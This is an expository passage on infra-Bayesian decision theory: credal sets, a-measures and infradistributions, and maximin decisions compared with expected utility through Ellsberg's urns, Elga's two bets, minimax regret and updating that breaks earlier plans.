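An infra-Bayesian agent can be unsure between two hypotheses in two ways. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a 0.3 probability of heads and the other gives it 0.7. If the agent considers them equally likely, it mixes them and values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. If it has no weights to give them, it keeps both in a set and values the bet at 0.3. It also values a bet on tails at 0.3.

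Aryal and colleagues call the weighted combination a *classical mixture* and the unweighted one a *Knightian mixture*. Both apply to sets as well as to single distributions. To form a classical mixture of K₁ and K₂, one takes every pair of members, one from each set, and averages each pair with the weights w₁ and w₂. A Knightian mixture is the union of the sets. Their worst-case values are

classical: w₁ × E_K₁[f] + w₂ × E_K₂[f]

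Knightian: the smaller of E_K₁[f] and E_K₂[f]

Kosoy and Appel describe the worst case as chosen by an imaginary adversary, whom they call Murphy. In a classical mixture, Murphy can choose the worst member of each set but cannot change the weights. In a Knightian mixture, Murphy also chooses the set.

The two operations can be nested in either order. Suppose a fair toss decides which of two boxes a coin comes from. The first box holds a single coin whose probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent has no idea which. The second holds a single coin whose probability of heads is 0.9. A bet on heads is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. Now suppose the agent knows what is in the boxes but has no idea which box the coin will come from. The first contains equal numbers of 0.3 and 0.7 coins, and the second contains equal numbers of 0.2 and 0.9 coins. The chance of heads is 0.5 with the first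 box and 0.55 with the second, so a bet on heads is worth 0.5 and a bet on tails 0.45.

A typical infra-Bayesian agent has a prior like a Bayesian one, except that each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The agent assigns weights to the hypotheses but not to the distributions within them. Kosoy keeps the weights because complex hypotheses are harder to learn, so a reasonable agent gives them less influence. But the theory also allows a prior without weights, or a set of priors. If every hypothesis contains just one distribution and the agent combines them with weights, the result is ordinary Bayesian theory.

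### Adding a scale and a constant

Credal sets are enough to state many hypotheses, but the general theory uses a richer object, mainly because an agent that learns from observations must keep account of rewards in the branches that those observations rule out. An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and λ and b are numbers that are not negative. It gives *f* the value

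λ × E_μ[f] + b

A distribution in a credal set is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0. The worst-case value over a set H of a-measures is the lowest of these values, or more exactly their greatest lower bound:

E_H[f] = inf over (λμ, b) in H of (λ × E_μ[f] + b)

Suppose we have two a-measures for a coin, and all rewards are between 0 and 1. The first, A, describes a fair coin, with λ = 1 and b = 0. The second, B, describes a coin that always lands tails, with λ = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

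| Bet | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 on heads | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pays 0.5 on heads | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pays 0.2 on heads | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pays 1 on tails | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No credal set gives these values. With a credal set, halving the payoffs always halves the worst-case value, but here reducing the payoff on heads from 1 to 0.5 leaves the value at 0.2.

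Many different sets of a-measures give the same worst-case values. For instance, let C be a coin that always lands heads, with λ = 0.4 and b = 0.6. If a bet pays *x* on heads and *y* on tails, its value is 0.4x + 0.6 under C and 0.5x + 0.5y under A. Since *x* and *y* are at most 1, C never gives the lower value, so adding it to the set changes nothing. *Upper completion* adds every such harmless point. To describe these points, Kosoy and Appel use signed a-measures, or *sa-measures*. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which *m* may give some outcomes a negative amount of probability, provided that *b* is large enough to keep the total value m(f) + b from being negative for any rewards between 0 and 1. (For an a-measure, m(f) is just λ × E_μ[f].) C is A plus an sa-measure that takes 0.1 from heads and 0.5 from tails and adds 0.6 to the constant. A set H is *upper complete* if

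H = H + {all sa-measures}

In other words, adding an sa-measure to a member of H always gives another member of H.

The *minimal points* of a set are the members that one cannot obtain by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another member. A, B and their mixtures are minimal, but C is not. The minimal points determine every worst-case value, and two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to at least one *f*. Minimal points also make computation possible. An infradistribution contains infinitely many points, but Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, which in this example are A and B.

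*Normalisation* replaces the requirement that probabilities add up to one. It requires

E_H[0] = 0 and E_H[1] = 1

where 0 and 1 stand for receiving no reward and full reward whatever happens. The set with corners A and B passes both tests. For a set that does not, one subtracts E_H[0] from every constant and then divides every *m* and every *b* by E_H[1] − E_H[0]. For example, a set whose only minimal point is half a fair coin plus 0.2 has E_H[0] = 0.2 and E_H[1] = 0.7. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.5 gives the ordinary fair coin. The procedure fails if the two values are equal. This happens only when the set has a single minimal point with λ = 0, so that the worst-case reward is the same whatever the agent does. A Bayesian meets the same obstacle when conditioning on an event of probability zero.

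An *infradistribution* is a nonempty set of sa-measures that is closed, convex, upper complete and normalised, and whose minimal points are all a-measures. A further technical condition prevents very small changes in the rewards from causing large changes in the worst-case value. Kosoy and Appel later extended the definition to any bounded rewards, including negative ones. In that version, upper completion allows only larger constants, because no constant could offset negative probability under every possible reward.

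### The same object as an expectation functional

Infradistributions have a second description that does not mention sets. Let h(f) stand for E_H[f]. This *h* is a *functional*, which takes a whole reward function and returns a number. For every infradistribution, it has these properties, along with the technical continuity condition:

- It is monotone, so if *f* is at least as large as *g* for every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
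- It is concave, so h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p × h(f) + (1 − p) × h(g) for every *p* between 0 and 1.
- It is normalised, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Concavity means that a mix of two bets is worth at least the weighted average of their separate values. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails are each worth 0.3 in the worst case, but half of each bet pays 0.5 however the coin lands. The mix is worth more because no single distribution in the set is the worst one for both bets.

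Kosoy and Appel prove the converse as well. Every functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which is the set of all sa-measures whose values never fall below *h*:

H = {(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f}

In the earlier example, for a bet that pays *s* on heads, A gives the line 0.5*s* and B gives the flat line 0.2. Their lower edge is the graph of *h*, which rises until *s* = 0.4 and is flat after that. The lines determine the edge, and we can recover the set from all the lines that lie on or above it. In higher dimensions the lines become planes, and the general procedure is the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard tool of convex analysis.

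The expectation functional of an ordinary probability distribution has the same properties, except that it is linear, so the concavity condition holds with equality. Infradistributions require only concavity but keep the other properties, which is why so much of probability theory has an infra-Bayesian counterpart. A classical mixture of infradistributions is the weighted average of their functionals, and a Knightian mixture is their minimum. The largest difference between two functionals over all reward functions gives a distance between infradistributions. Functionals also often make proofs easier. For example, mixing two infradistributions and then relabelling the outcomes gives the same result as relabelling first. Proving this with functionals takes a couple of lines, while proving it with sets requires checking every condition in the definition.

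The product of two infradistributions depends on their order, unlike the joint distribution of two independent coins in probability theory. Suppose one coin is fair, the agent knows nothing about the other, and a bet pays 1 if they match. If the unknown coin lands first, its result cannot depend on the fair toss, and the bet is worth 0.5. If the fair coin lands first, Murphy can choose the opposite result for the unknown coin every time, and the bet is worth 0.

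### Variants and their names

The literature uses several versions of these objects, and their names have changed since 2020.

| Variant | What represents the agent's beliefs | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | A credal set, so that every minimal point has λ = 1 and b = 0 | Crisp infradistribution, imprecise belief |
| General | Any infradistribution | None in common use |
| Fuzzy | An infradistribution whose minimal points all have b = 0, or all have λ = 1, or all have λ + b = 1 | Homogeneous, C-additive and cohomogeneous, in that order |
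| Physicalist | A set of distributions with possibly missing probability, over computations and physical states | Ultracontribution |

An infradistribution that meets any two of the three fuzzy conditions is crisp. An *infrakernel* is a rule that assigns an infradistribution to every input. For example, an infrakernel could represent the two-lever bird's knowledge that the left lever gives a seed with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability at most 0.25. A *law* is an infrakernel that takes the agent's policy as input and outputs an infradistribution over histories. Posts from 2020 call a law a belief function, which has an unrelated meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory.

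The word "crisp" comes from fuzzy logic, in which an object can belong to a set to some degree. An agent using a credal set is guaranteed its worst-case value only if the true distribution is a member. In the fuzzy variant, the guarantee weakens gradually, and the constant *b* measures how far a distribution is from full membership. Suppose the minimal points are the mixtures of a fair coin with *b* = 0 and a coin with heads probability 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. A bet on heads is worth the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.1, which is 0.4. If the true probability is 0.5, the agent gets at least this much on average, and if it is 0.3, the agent falls short by at most 0.1.

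This partly answers an old objection to credal sets, that an agent unable to name one exact probability should not be able to name two exact endpoints either. The objection is less serious than it looks even for credal sets, because an endpoint that is too cautious only weakens the guarantee, while a wrong single probability can make it false. But an agent that widens its intervals too far values every bet at close to its lowest payoff.

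*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021, presents a version of the theory that removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. An ordinary hypothesis predicts the agent's observations, so the agent can use the laws of physics as a hypothesis only after adding complicated rules for translating particles and fields into, say, the pixels of its camera. Kosoy told Filan that this distorts the agent's judgment of which hypotheses are simple. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because that is a small addition to a theory about pixels, even though it would be an absurd addition to a theory about physics.

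A physicalist hypothesis covers physical states and the results of computations together. A construction called the *bridge transform* determines which computations the physical world runs, and the agent then looks for places where its own source code is running. The agent expects to observe the inputs its code receives there. This version needs Knightian uncertainty about the results of programs, because with a single distribution the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

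Kosoy considers how general the sets need to be an open question. Physicalism seems to work better with the cohomogeneous class than with credal sets, but her work on learning algorithms points to a class even narrower than credal sets.

### The debt to imprecise probability

Credal sets and worst-case expected values are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes the long history of such models. George Boole worked on incompletely specified probabilities in the 1850s, and John Maynard Keynes reasoned with intervals in 1921. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent beliefs. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its name.

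Walley's central concept is the *lower prevision* of a gamble, the highest price at which an agent is sure it would buy the gamble. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, the agent would pay up to 0.28 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and would sell the bet for 0.7 or more. Between those prices, it need not do either. A set of lower previsions corresponds to a closed convex set of distributions, those under which each gamble's expected value is at least its lower prevision. The duality between infradistributions and functionals extends this correspondence to sets with scales and constants.

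Kosoy and Appel give slightly different accounts of how they came to use these ideas. Kosoy describes their approach as bringing in concepts from imprecise probability. Appel wrote in 2020 that they had arrived at sets of distributions independently and later found the earlier work, including Shige Peng's book on nonlinear expectations. He also expected that their first few theorems already existed in a more general form somewhere in convex analysis.

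Aryal and colleagues single out the constant *b* as the difference between infra-Bayesianism and a direct application of credal sets. The constant is meant to make updating consistent with earlier plans, but Kosoy told Filan that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule, which they expressed as partial orders over policies. She claims three things as new: the formulation in terms of a-measures and concave functionals, the combination with regret bounds and other concepts from reinforcement learning, and the application to problems in which the environment contains predictors of the agent. Reinforcement learning already had worst-case planning in research on *robust* Markov decision processes, which dates back to at least 2005. There, agents plan against the least favourable model in a set, although typically in environments that do not depend on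 the agent's policy.

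## Choosing by the worst case, compared with maximising expected utility

Under the maximin rule, an agent whose beliefs form a credal set chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. This rule compares expected values, not outcomes. If an agent knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, its credal set contains only one distribution. The worst-case expected value of a bet on heads is then the bet's ordinary expected value, even though its worst outcome is a loss. Maximin therefore agrees with expected utility maximisation whenever the agent has exact probabilities. An agent that compared worst outcomes instead would refuse almost any risk, however small its probability.

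### Ellsberg's two urns

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares the two rules on Ellsberg's best-known example. A known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. An unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in undisclosed proportions. An experimenter draws one ball from each urn and asks people to value four bets, one for each combination of urn and colour. Each bet pays $100 if the ball from its urn is its colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but value bets on the unknown urn less than bets on the known one.

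No expected-utility maximiser values the bets this way. If it assigns probability ζ to red, the bet on red is worth 100ζ and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − ζ), so the two bets on any one urn are worth $100 in total. At least one bet on the unknown urn must be worth $50 or more, and at least one bet on the known urn must be worth $50 or less. This holds whatever prior the agent has for each urn.

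Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the pattern either. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think red less likely in the unknown urn, however they value money. If they also prefer the known urn for black, they must think black less likely in the unknown urn too. Their probabilities for the unknown urn would then sum to less than one.

A credal set reproduces the pattern. Suppose the agent's probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. In the worst case, the bet on red is worth 100 × 0.3 = 30, and the bet on black is worth 100 × (1 − 0.7) = 30.

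| What the agent holds | Lowest probability of winning $100 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red or black from the known urn | 0.5 | $50 |
| Red from the unknown urn | 0.3 | $30 |
| Black from the unknown urn | 0.3 | $30 |
| Both bets on the unknown urn | 1 | $100 |

The two $30 bets are worth $100 together because no single distribution is the worst for both, as with the earlier mix of bets on a coin. An agent that holds both wins exactly one of them, whatever the urn contains.

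Ellsberg's example shows how people choose, but this does not settle how an agent should choose. Kosoy's main reason for using worst-case values is that they provide a guarantee when the true distribution is in the set.

### The axiom that maximin gives up

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of expected utility depends on an axiom called *independence*. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, independence requires it to be indifferent between a lottery that yields X or Z and the same lottery with Y in place of X.

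Maximin violates this axiom. Let X be the bet on red from the unknown urn and Y the bet on black, each worth $30, and let Z be the bet on red again. A fair toss between X and Z always yields the bet on red, which is worth $30. A fair toss between Y and Z yields black or red with equal probability. If the urn's true probability of red is *q*, this lottery is worth

0.5 × 100q + 0.5 × 100(1 − q) = $50

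The value doesn't depend on *q*, so it is also the worst-case value. The agent is indifferent between the two bets but would pay $20 more for a coin toss between them.

A defender of independence finds this odd, because once the coin has landed the agent will hold one of two bets that it values at $30 each. The maximin agent answers that the toss works as a hedge, because before the coin lands, a shortage of red balls lowers the expected payoff of one bet by exactly as much as it raises that of the other.

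Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that weaker axioms lead to maximin. Their axioms require independence only when Z is a payoff that does not depend on the unknown state, such as a certain $40. Mixing in such a payoff cannot hedge anything. A fair toss between $40 and either of the $30 bets is worth $35, so the agent is indifferent between the two tosses, as it was between the bets. They also add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*: if an agent is indifferent between two options, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these axioms, along with standard conditions such as transitive preferences, exactly when it acts as if it had a utility function and a credal set and chose by maximin.

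This theorem gives maximin the same kind of support that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave expected utility. But the uncertainty aversion axiom assumes much of what a critic would dispute, since it rules out an agent that likes ambiguous bets. The theorem also does not determine how large the set of probability distributions should be, and an ordinary Bayesian satisfies all the axioms with a set containing only one.

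General infradistributions, which add scales and constants to the distributions, can violate even the weaker form of independence. In the earlier example with a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth the same as a certain 0.2. Halving both payoffs reduces the value of the certain payment to 0.1, but the bet is still worth 0.2.

This extra freedom changes how much an agent should stake. With a credal set and rewards proportional to money, an agent offered one bet at fixed odds does best to stake either everything or nothing. With a general infradistribution, the best stake may lie in between. In an example of Kosoy's, one corner is a coin that always lands heads, with scale 3, and the other is a coin that always lands tails, with scale 1. An agent with $0.50 may bet any part of it at even odds. If it stakes *s* on tails, its value is 3(0.5 − *s*)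 under the heads coin and 0.5 + *s* under the tails coin. The agent maximises the smaller value by staking $0.25, which makes both values 0.75. The theory can therefore also represent many forms of ordinary risk aversion as uncertainty about the world.

### When a coin toss helps

An expected-utility maximiser never needs to randomise, but in Ellsberg's example a maximin agent gains from it. If the agent may bet on only one colour from the unknown urn, choosing the colour by a fair coin toss raises its worst-case expected payoff from $30 to $50.

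Kosoy's thesis notes that maximin has the same structure as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The minimax theorem for such games gives another way to calculate the $50. It says that a player who can randomise can guarantee the same expected payoff as if the opponent had to reveal its strategy first. If nature had to reveal the urn's composition first, the most harmful urn would be half red, and the agent could then expect $50 from either colour.

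Tossing a coin is also optimal in this one decision for a Bayesian who gives red a probability of 0.5. However, this Bayesian would be equally happy to bet on red without tossing, and would pay up to $50 for that bet. The maximin agent would pay at most $30 for it, as if the probability of red were 0.3, and at most $30 for the bet on black, as if the probability of red were 0.7. The least favourable distribution changes with the decision, so no single prior can reproduce all the agent's choices.

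The coin helps only if the ball's colour cannot depend on the toss. Suppose it can, and the chance of red is 0.3 when the coin selects the bet on red and 0.7 when it selects the bet on black. Both chances are within the range the agent considers possible, but the agent wins 30 per cent of the time whichever way the coin lands. The lottery is then worth $30, the same as either bet alone.

Gelb works with deterministic policies for this reason, and she treats the random number generator as part of the environment. The agent can still randomise its choices by requesting a draw with certain probabilities as its action, and its next observation includes the result. Some hypotheses may then describe a fair generator, and others one that is biased or controlled by something in the environment. Kosoy's thesis likewise describes a theory of randomised decisions as a special case of a deterministic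 theory in which each "decision" is a probability distribution.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects such probabilities to choices. He starts with an example in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence seems to support no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10 to 80 per cent.

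He offers two bets on a proposition H to an agent that cares only about money. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered A and then B, and that it will learn nothing about H in between. An agent with an exact probability for H accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one.

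Suppose instead that the probability of H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Taken singly, the bets have these worst-case values:

A: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −$5

B: 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −$7.50

An agent that considers each bet alone refuses both and gets nothing. Had it accepted both, it would have won $15 on one and lost $10 on the other, for a certain gain of $5. Elga considers refusing both plainly irrational, and he includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among the rules that allow it.

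Elga was wrong about maximin, as he conceded two years later in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed the point on him in correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made it independently. The agent knows that B is coming, so it can work out what it will do then. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the calculation.

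| Earlier choice | Worst-case value of accepting B | Worst-case value of refusing B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | +$5 | −$5 |
| Refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will accept B if it has accepted A and refuse B if it has refused A. Its decision about A is therefore a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts A. An infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same result by comparing whole policies at the start, since the table's four values are also the values of its four possible plans. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's conclusion, arguing that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

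The reply works only if the agent expects the second bet. Without notice of B, it refuses A as a bad gamble and later refuses B for the same reason. If it thinks B will follow with probability *r*, whether or not H is true, accepting A and then B if offered has a worst-case value of

5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5

The agent therefore accepts A only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to follow. This is a limitation, but not the irrationality Elga described, because his agent knows about both bets from the beginning.

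Another drawback is that the agent cannot value bets one at a time. Accepting B alone lowers its worst-case value by $7.50, but accepting B after A raises it by $10. To value any bet on H, the agent has to consider everything else it owns or expects to own that depends on H. An expected-value maximiser that cares only about money can add up the values of separate bets.

Elga raises a related objection to two other defences of imprecise probabilities, which tell an agent to follow a plan or to avoid irrational sequences of choices. In one case, Sally has refused A and is now offered B. In another, she is offered only B. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both cases, so Elga argues that rationality can't require her to accept it in one and permit her to refuse it in the other. Maximin meets this requirement, because Sally refuses B both times. She accepts B only when she already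 holds A, and then, as Mahtani observes, her options are different, since A and B together guarantee a profit while B alone is risky.

Elga also listed drawbacks of maximin when he made his concession. Maximin breaks some classical axioms of decision theory, as the coin toss between Ellsberg's bets shows. It can also require an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information, a result Elga credits to Seidenfeld. That problem does not arise with Elga's two bets, since the agent receives no evidence between them, but it matters for any agent that learns.

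Mahtani tries to revive the objection by questioning whether the agent can predict its own choices. Her example is a bet on whether it will rain in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025, which was years away when she wrote. Most people have no exact probability for this. They would pay one cent for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and they would refuse to pay 99 cents. At 45 cents they decide on a whim and could easily have decided the other way. She takes such unstable betting to be the mark of imprecise probabilities. After refusing A, the agent is in effect offered $1 tickets on H at 40 cents each, which is well inside its probability range of 0.1 to 0.8. If its choices in that range are unstable, it cannot know in advance what it will do about B, and the backward reasoning fails.

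This is a serious problem for the claim that maximin describes how people with vague beliefs behave. It is a weaker objection to infra-Bayesianism, which specifies how an agent should choose. An agent that reliably follows maximin with a fixed credal set is unstable only when two options tie. Mahtani allows that the rule's defenders could treat it as a model of rational behaviour, but she adds that a model people need not literally follow can't support the reply to Elga. However, an agent could be designed to follow the rule literally.

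Elga also objects to rules that turn a range of probabilities into an exact price. If the probability of H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, an agent that bets by the midpoint would pay exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga asks why evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price. Maximin also gives an exact price, $10, but Elga is arguing against the view that vague evidence forbids precision, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't rely on. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions because it cannot count on having the true one among its hypotheses, and $10 is the most it can pay without losing money on average under any distribution in the set.

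### Why not average, and how much a remote disaster counts

Replacing the set by its average would remove much of the caution, but it would bring back the need for realizability, as Kosoy argued above. In her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she added that a wrong guess about one part of the world can distort what the agent learns about another. For example, the even bits of a sequence might follow a pattern while the odd bits do not. If a Bayesian agent wrongly assumes that the odd bits are uniformly random, its posterior may fail to settle on the correct pattern for the even bits, even though one of its hypotheses describes that pattern correctly.

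The charge of pessimism is harder to answer when the worst case is a catastrophe. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts objected that he could die of a stroke within seconds, but he doesn't choose his plans by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent has a weighted prior over many hypotheses and applies the worst case only within each one, so it assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". For example, one hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

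A coin shows how the weights work. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and weight 0.1 to total ignorance, under which any probability is possible. Bets that pay 1 on heads or on tails have these values:

Heads: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63

Tails: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27

The agent clearly prefers heads. Total ignorance contributes zero to each bet, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Without weights, the combined set would contain every distribution, so both bets would be worth zero and the agent could not rank them.

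Kosoy and Appel give the same answer about a meteor that might kill the agent at any moment. The agent might give 95 per cent probability to an ordinary world and 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which anything might happen. Every action has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis cannot affect the choice. A hypothesis under which everything will be wonderful whatever the agent does cannot affect it either.

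A disaster hypothesis does affect the choice when some actions do better than others under it. Suppose a precaution would gain *d* under the meteor hypothesis and lose *c* in the ordinary world. The agent takes it only if 0.05 × *d* exceeds 0.95 × *c*, so the gain must be more than nineteen times the loss. The agent might phone its parents, but it wouldn't abandon its work. Another reader worried that a maximin agent would destroy energy and other resources to keep a hostile world from using them. By the same comparison, the agent would do this only if the hypotheses that favour destroying them had enough weight for the gain to exceed the loss in worlds where the resources are useful.

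Even with the weights, ignorance can change what the agent chooses. If the agent can have a certain 0.65 in place of the bet on heads, it takes the money, because 0.65 is more than 0.63. A Bayesian who treated the tenth it is ignorant about as a fair coin would value the bet at 0.68 and take it. If the agent is equally ignorant about whether it will receive the money, the payment is worth only 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and the agent prefers the bet. How pessimistic the agent's choices look therefore depends on whether its ignorance affects all its options equally.

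Giving probabilities to hypotheses but not to the distributions inside them may seem inconsistent. One defence is that the agent could start with a prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to use, giving the simpler ones more weight. It could then replace each with a coarser hypothesis that is easy enough to compute with and is true whenever the detailed one is. The weights carry over, and the dropped details become Knightian uncertainty.

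This answers the claim that any conceivable catastrophe must dominate a maximin agent's choices, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. An agent may have many hypotheses under which it is doomed unless it performs one exact sequence of actions. If such hypotheses dominate its prior, it will follow the sequence required by the hypothesis with the most weight. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI has the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer maximising expected utility.

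### Whether other rules reduce to maximin

The weights don't explain why the agent should use the worst case within each hypothesis. It could instead use the best case, a rule called *maximax*. For Ellsberg's unknown urn, maximax values the bets on red and black at $70 each. An agent that pays $70 for the bet on red when the urn is 30 per cent red loses $40 on average. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it provides a guarantee, and the best case provides no comparable one.

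*Minimax regret* is a more serious rival. An option's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best option's under the true distribution, and this rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent must choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a certain 0.4. Maximin chooses the certain 0.4, because the bet is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. Minimax regret chooses the bet, because the bet's regret is at most 0.1 (when the probability is 0.3), while the regret of the certain payment can reach 0.3 (when the probability is 0.7).

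Kosoy claims that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. The constants in a-measures make the reduction easy to see. For each distribution in the set, let V* be the expected reward of the best option under it, and add the constant 1 − V*. The value of an option then becomes

expected reward + 1 − V* = 1 − regret

Maximising the lowest of these values is the same as minimising the largest regret. In the coin example, V* is 0.4 when the probability of heads is 0.3, and 0.7 when it is 0.7, so the constants at the two ends are 0.6 and 0.3. The bet is now worth at least 0.9 and the certain payment at least 0.7, so maximin chooses the bet.

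Kosoy also claims, more broadly, that virtually any guarantee a designer might want could be expressed in infra-Bayesian form. She bases this on a theorem that she described as unpublished. It concerns a series of increasingly strict requirements on a policy, each setting a minimum expected reward for every environment. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose maximin policy is exactly the one that meets the strictest achievable requirement.

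If the theorem is right, a designer who wants guarantees loses little by working with maximin. But the theorem doesn't imply that the worst case over an ordinary credal set is the best standard for a particular decision. In the regret example, the constants came from the payoffs, not from what the agent knew about the coin. An agent with the same knowledge but different options would need different constants. The hypothesis then describes a combination of the world and the agent's aims, so we can't ask whether it is true of the world, as we can with a credal set. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt when he asked Kosoy whether some fact about the world should determine the set.

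Kosoy has also looked for decision rules that could replace maximin. She found that requiring some natural classes of hypotheses to be learnable constrains the candidates surprisingly strongly.

### Nature is not an adversary

Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary adversary Murphy, a name open to the objection that nature does not try to harm anyone. One critic compared Murphy to entropy, which tends to undo whatever an agent has arranged, but he argued that the comparison fails where things are already worse than random. Someone who scores below 20 per cent on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing, and an old minefield is worse than a wasteland. Disorder would improve both situations, but a worst-case reasoner would not count on it.

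The agent's worst-case score on the quiz also depends on its access to randomness. If the agent knows nothing about the correct answers, any fixed set of responses has a worst-case score of zero. Guessing with a random generator that the examiner could not have predicted guarantees an average of 20 per cent. The agent gets that benefit only if its hypotheses include the assumption that the generator is independent of the correct answers.

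Another critic imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle, and that records the particle's behaviour on a badly secured computer. The critic argued that the agent, assuming the worst about the particle, would conclude that the data had turned the computer into a hostile superintelligence, and might blow up the laboratory. Kosoy denied this, saying that the agent does not start out completely ignorant about everything it cannot predict, since many hypotheses in its prior restrict what the particle can do. The reply is sound if those hypotheses have enough weight, so sensible behaviour again depends on the prior.

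Kosoy's thesis describes the opponent as a mathematical representation of aversion to the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty. On this reading, maximin doesn't involve believing that nature is hostile, and its guarantee holds even if nature isn't. But the agent still chooses as it would against an enemy, which lowers its average gain when there is none. If Ellsberg's unknown urn is in fact half red, an agent that refuses to pay $40 for the bet on red gives up an average gain of $10. The loss depends on the width of the set. With a range of 0.49 to 0.51, the agent would pay up to $49 and could give up at most $2 on average, even if the true probability were 0.51.

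## Updating on evidence without abandoning earlier plans

Elga's complaint that maximin can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information applies to agents that update in the most obvious way, which economists call *full Bayesian updating*. Such an agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its credal set, then takes the worst case over the results. It may plan how to act if it receives certain evidence, then abandon the plan when it receives that evidence.

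### An urn with three colours

One-third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability *q* of drawing black can therefore be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − *q*. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

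Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. The plan "black" pays on black and yellow, which make up two-thirds of the balls whatever *q* is, so it is worth 2/3. The plan "red" pays on red and yellow, whose combined probability is 1 − *q* and could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red becomes

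(1/3) / (1/3 + q)

which ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has no black ones. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent switches to red.

By switching, the agent ends up with a plan that it valued at 1/3 before the draw. Betting on black without hearing anything about the ball would be worth 2/3, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 not to be told. Foresight solved maximin's problem with Elga's two bets, but it doesn't solve this one. An agent that foresees the switch can only avoid the information or find some way to bind itself to its earlier plan.

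The reversal also occurs under less extreme ignorance. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn in which one-third of the balls are black, between 1/4 and 5/12 are red, and the rest are yellow. If yellow pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes, the agent plans to bet on red, because that plan is worth 2/3 and betting on black is worth only 7/12. After hearing "not yellow", the agent values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7, and switches to black.

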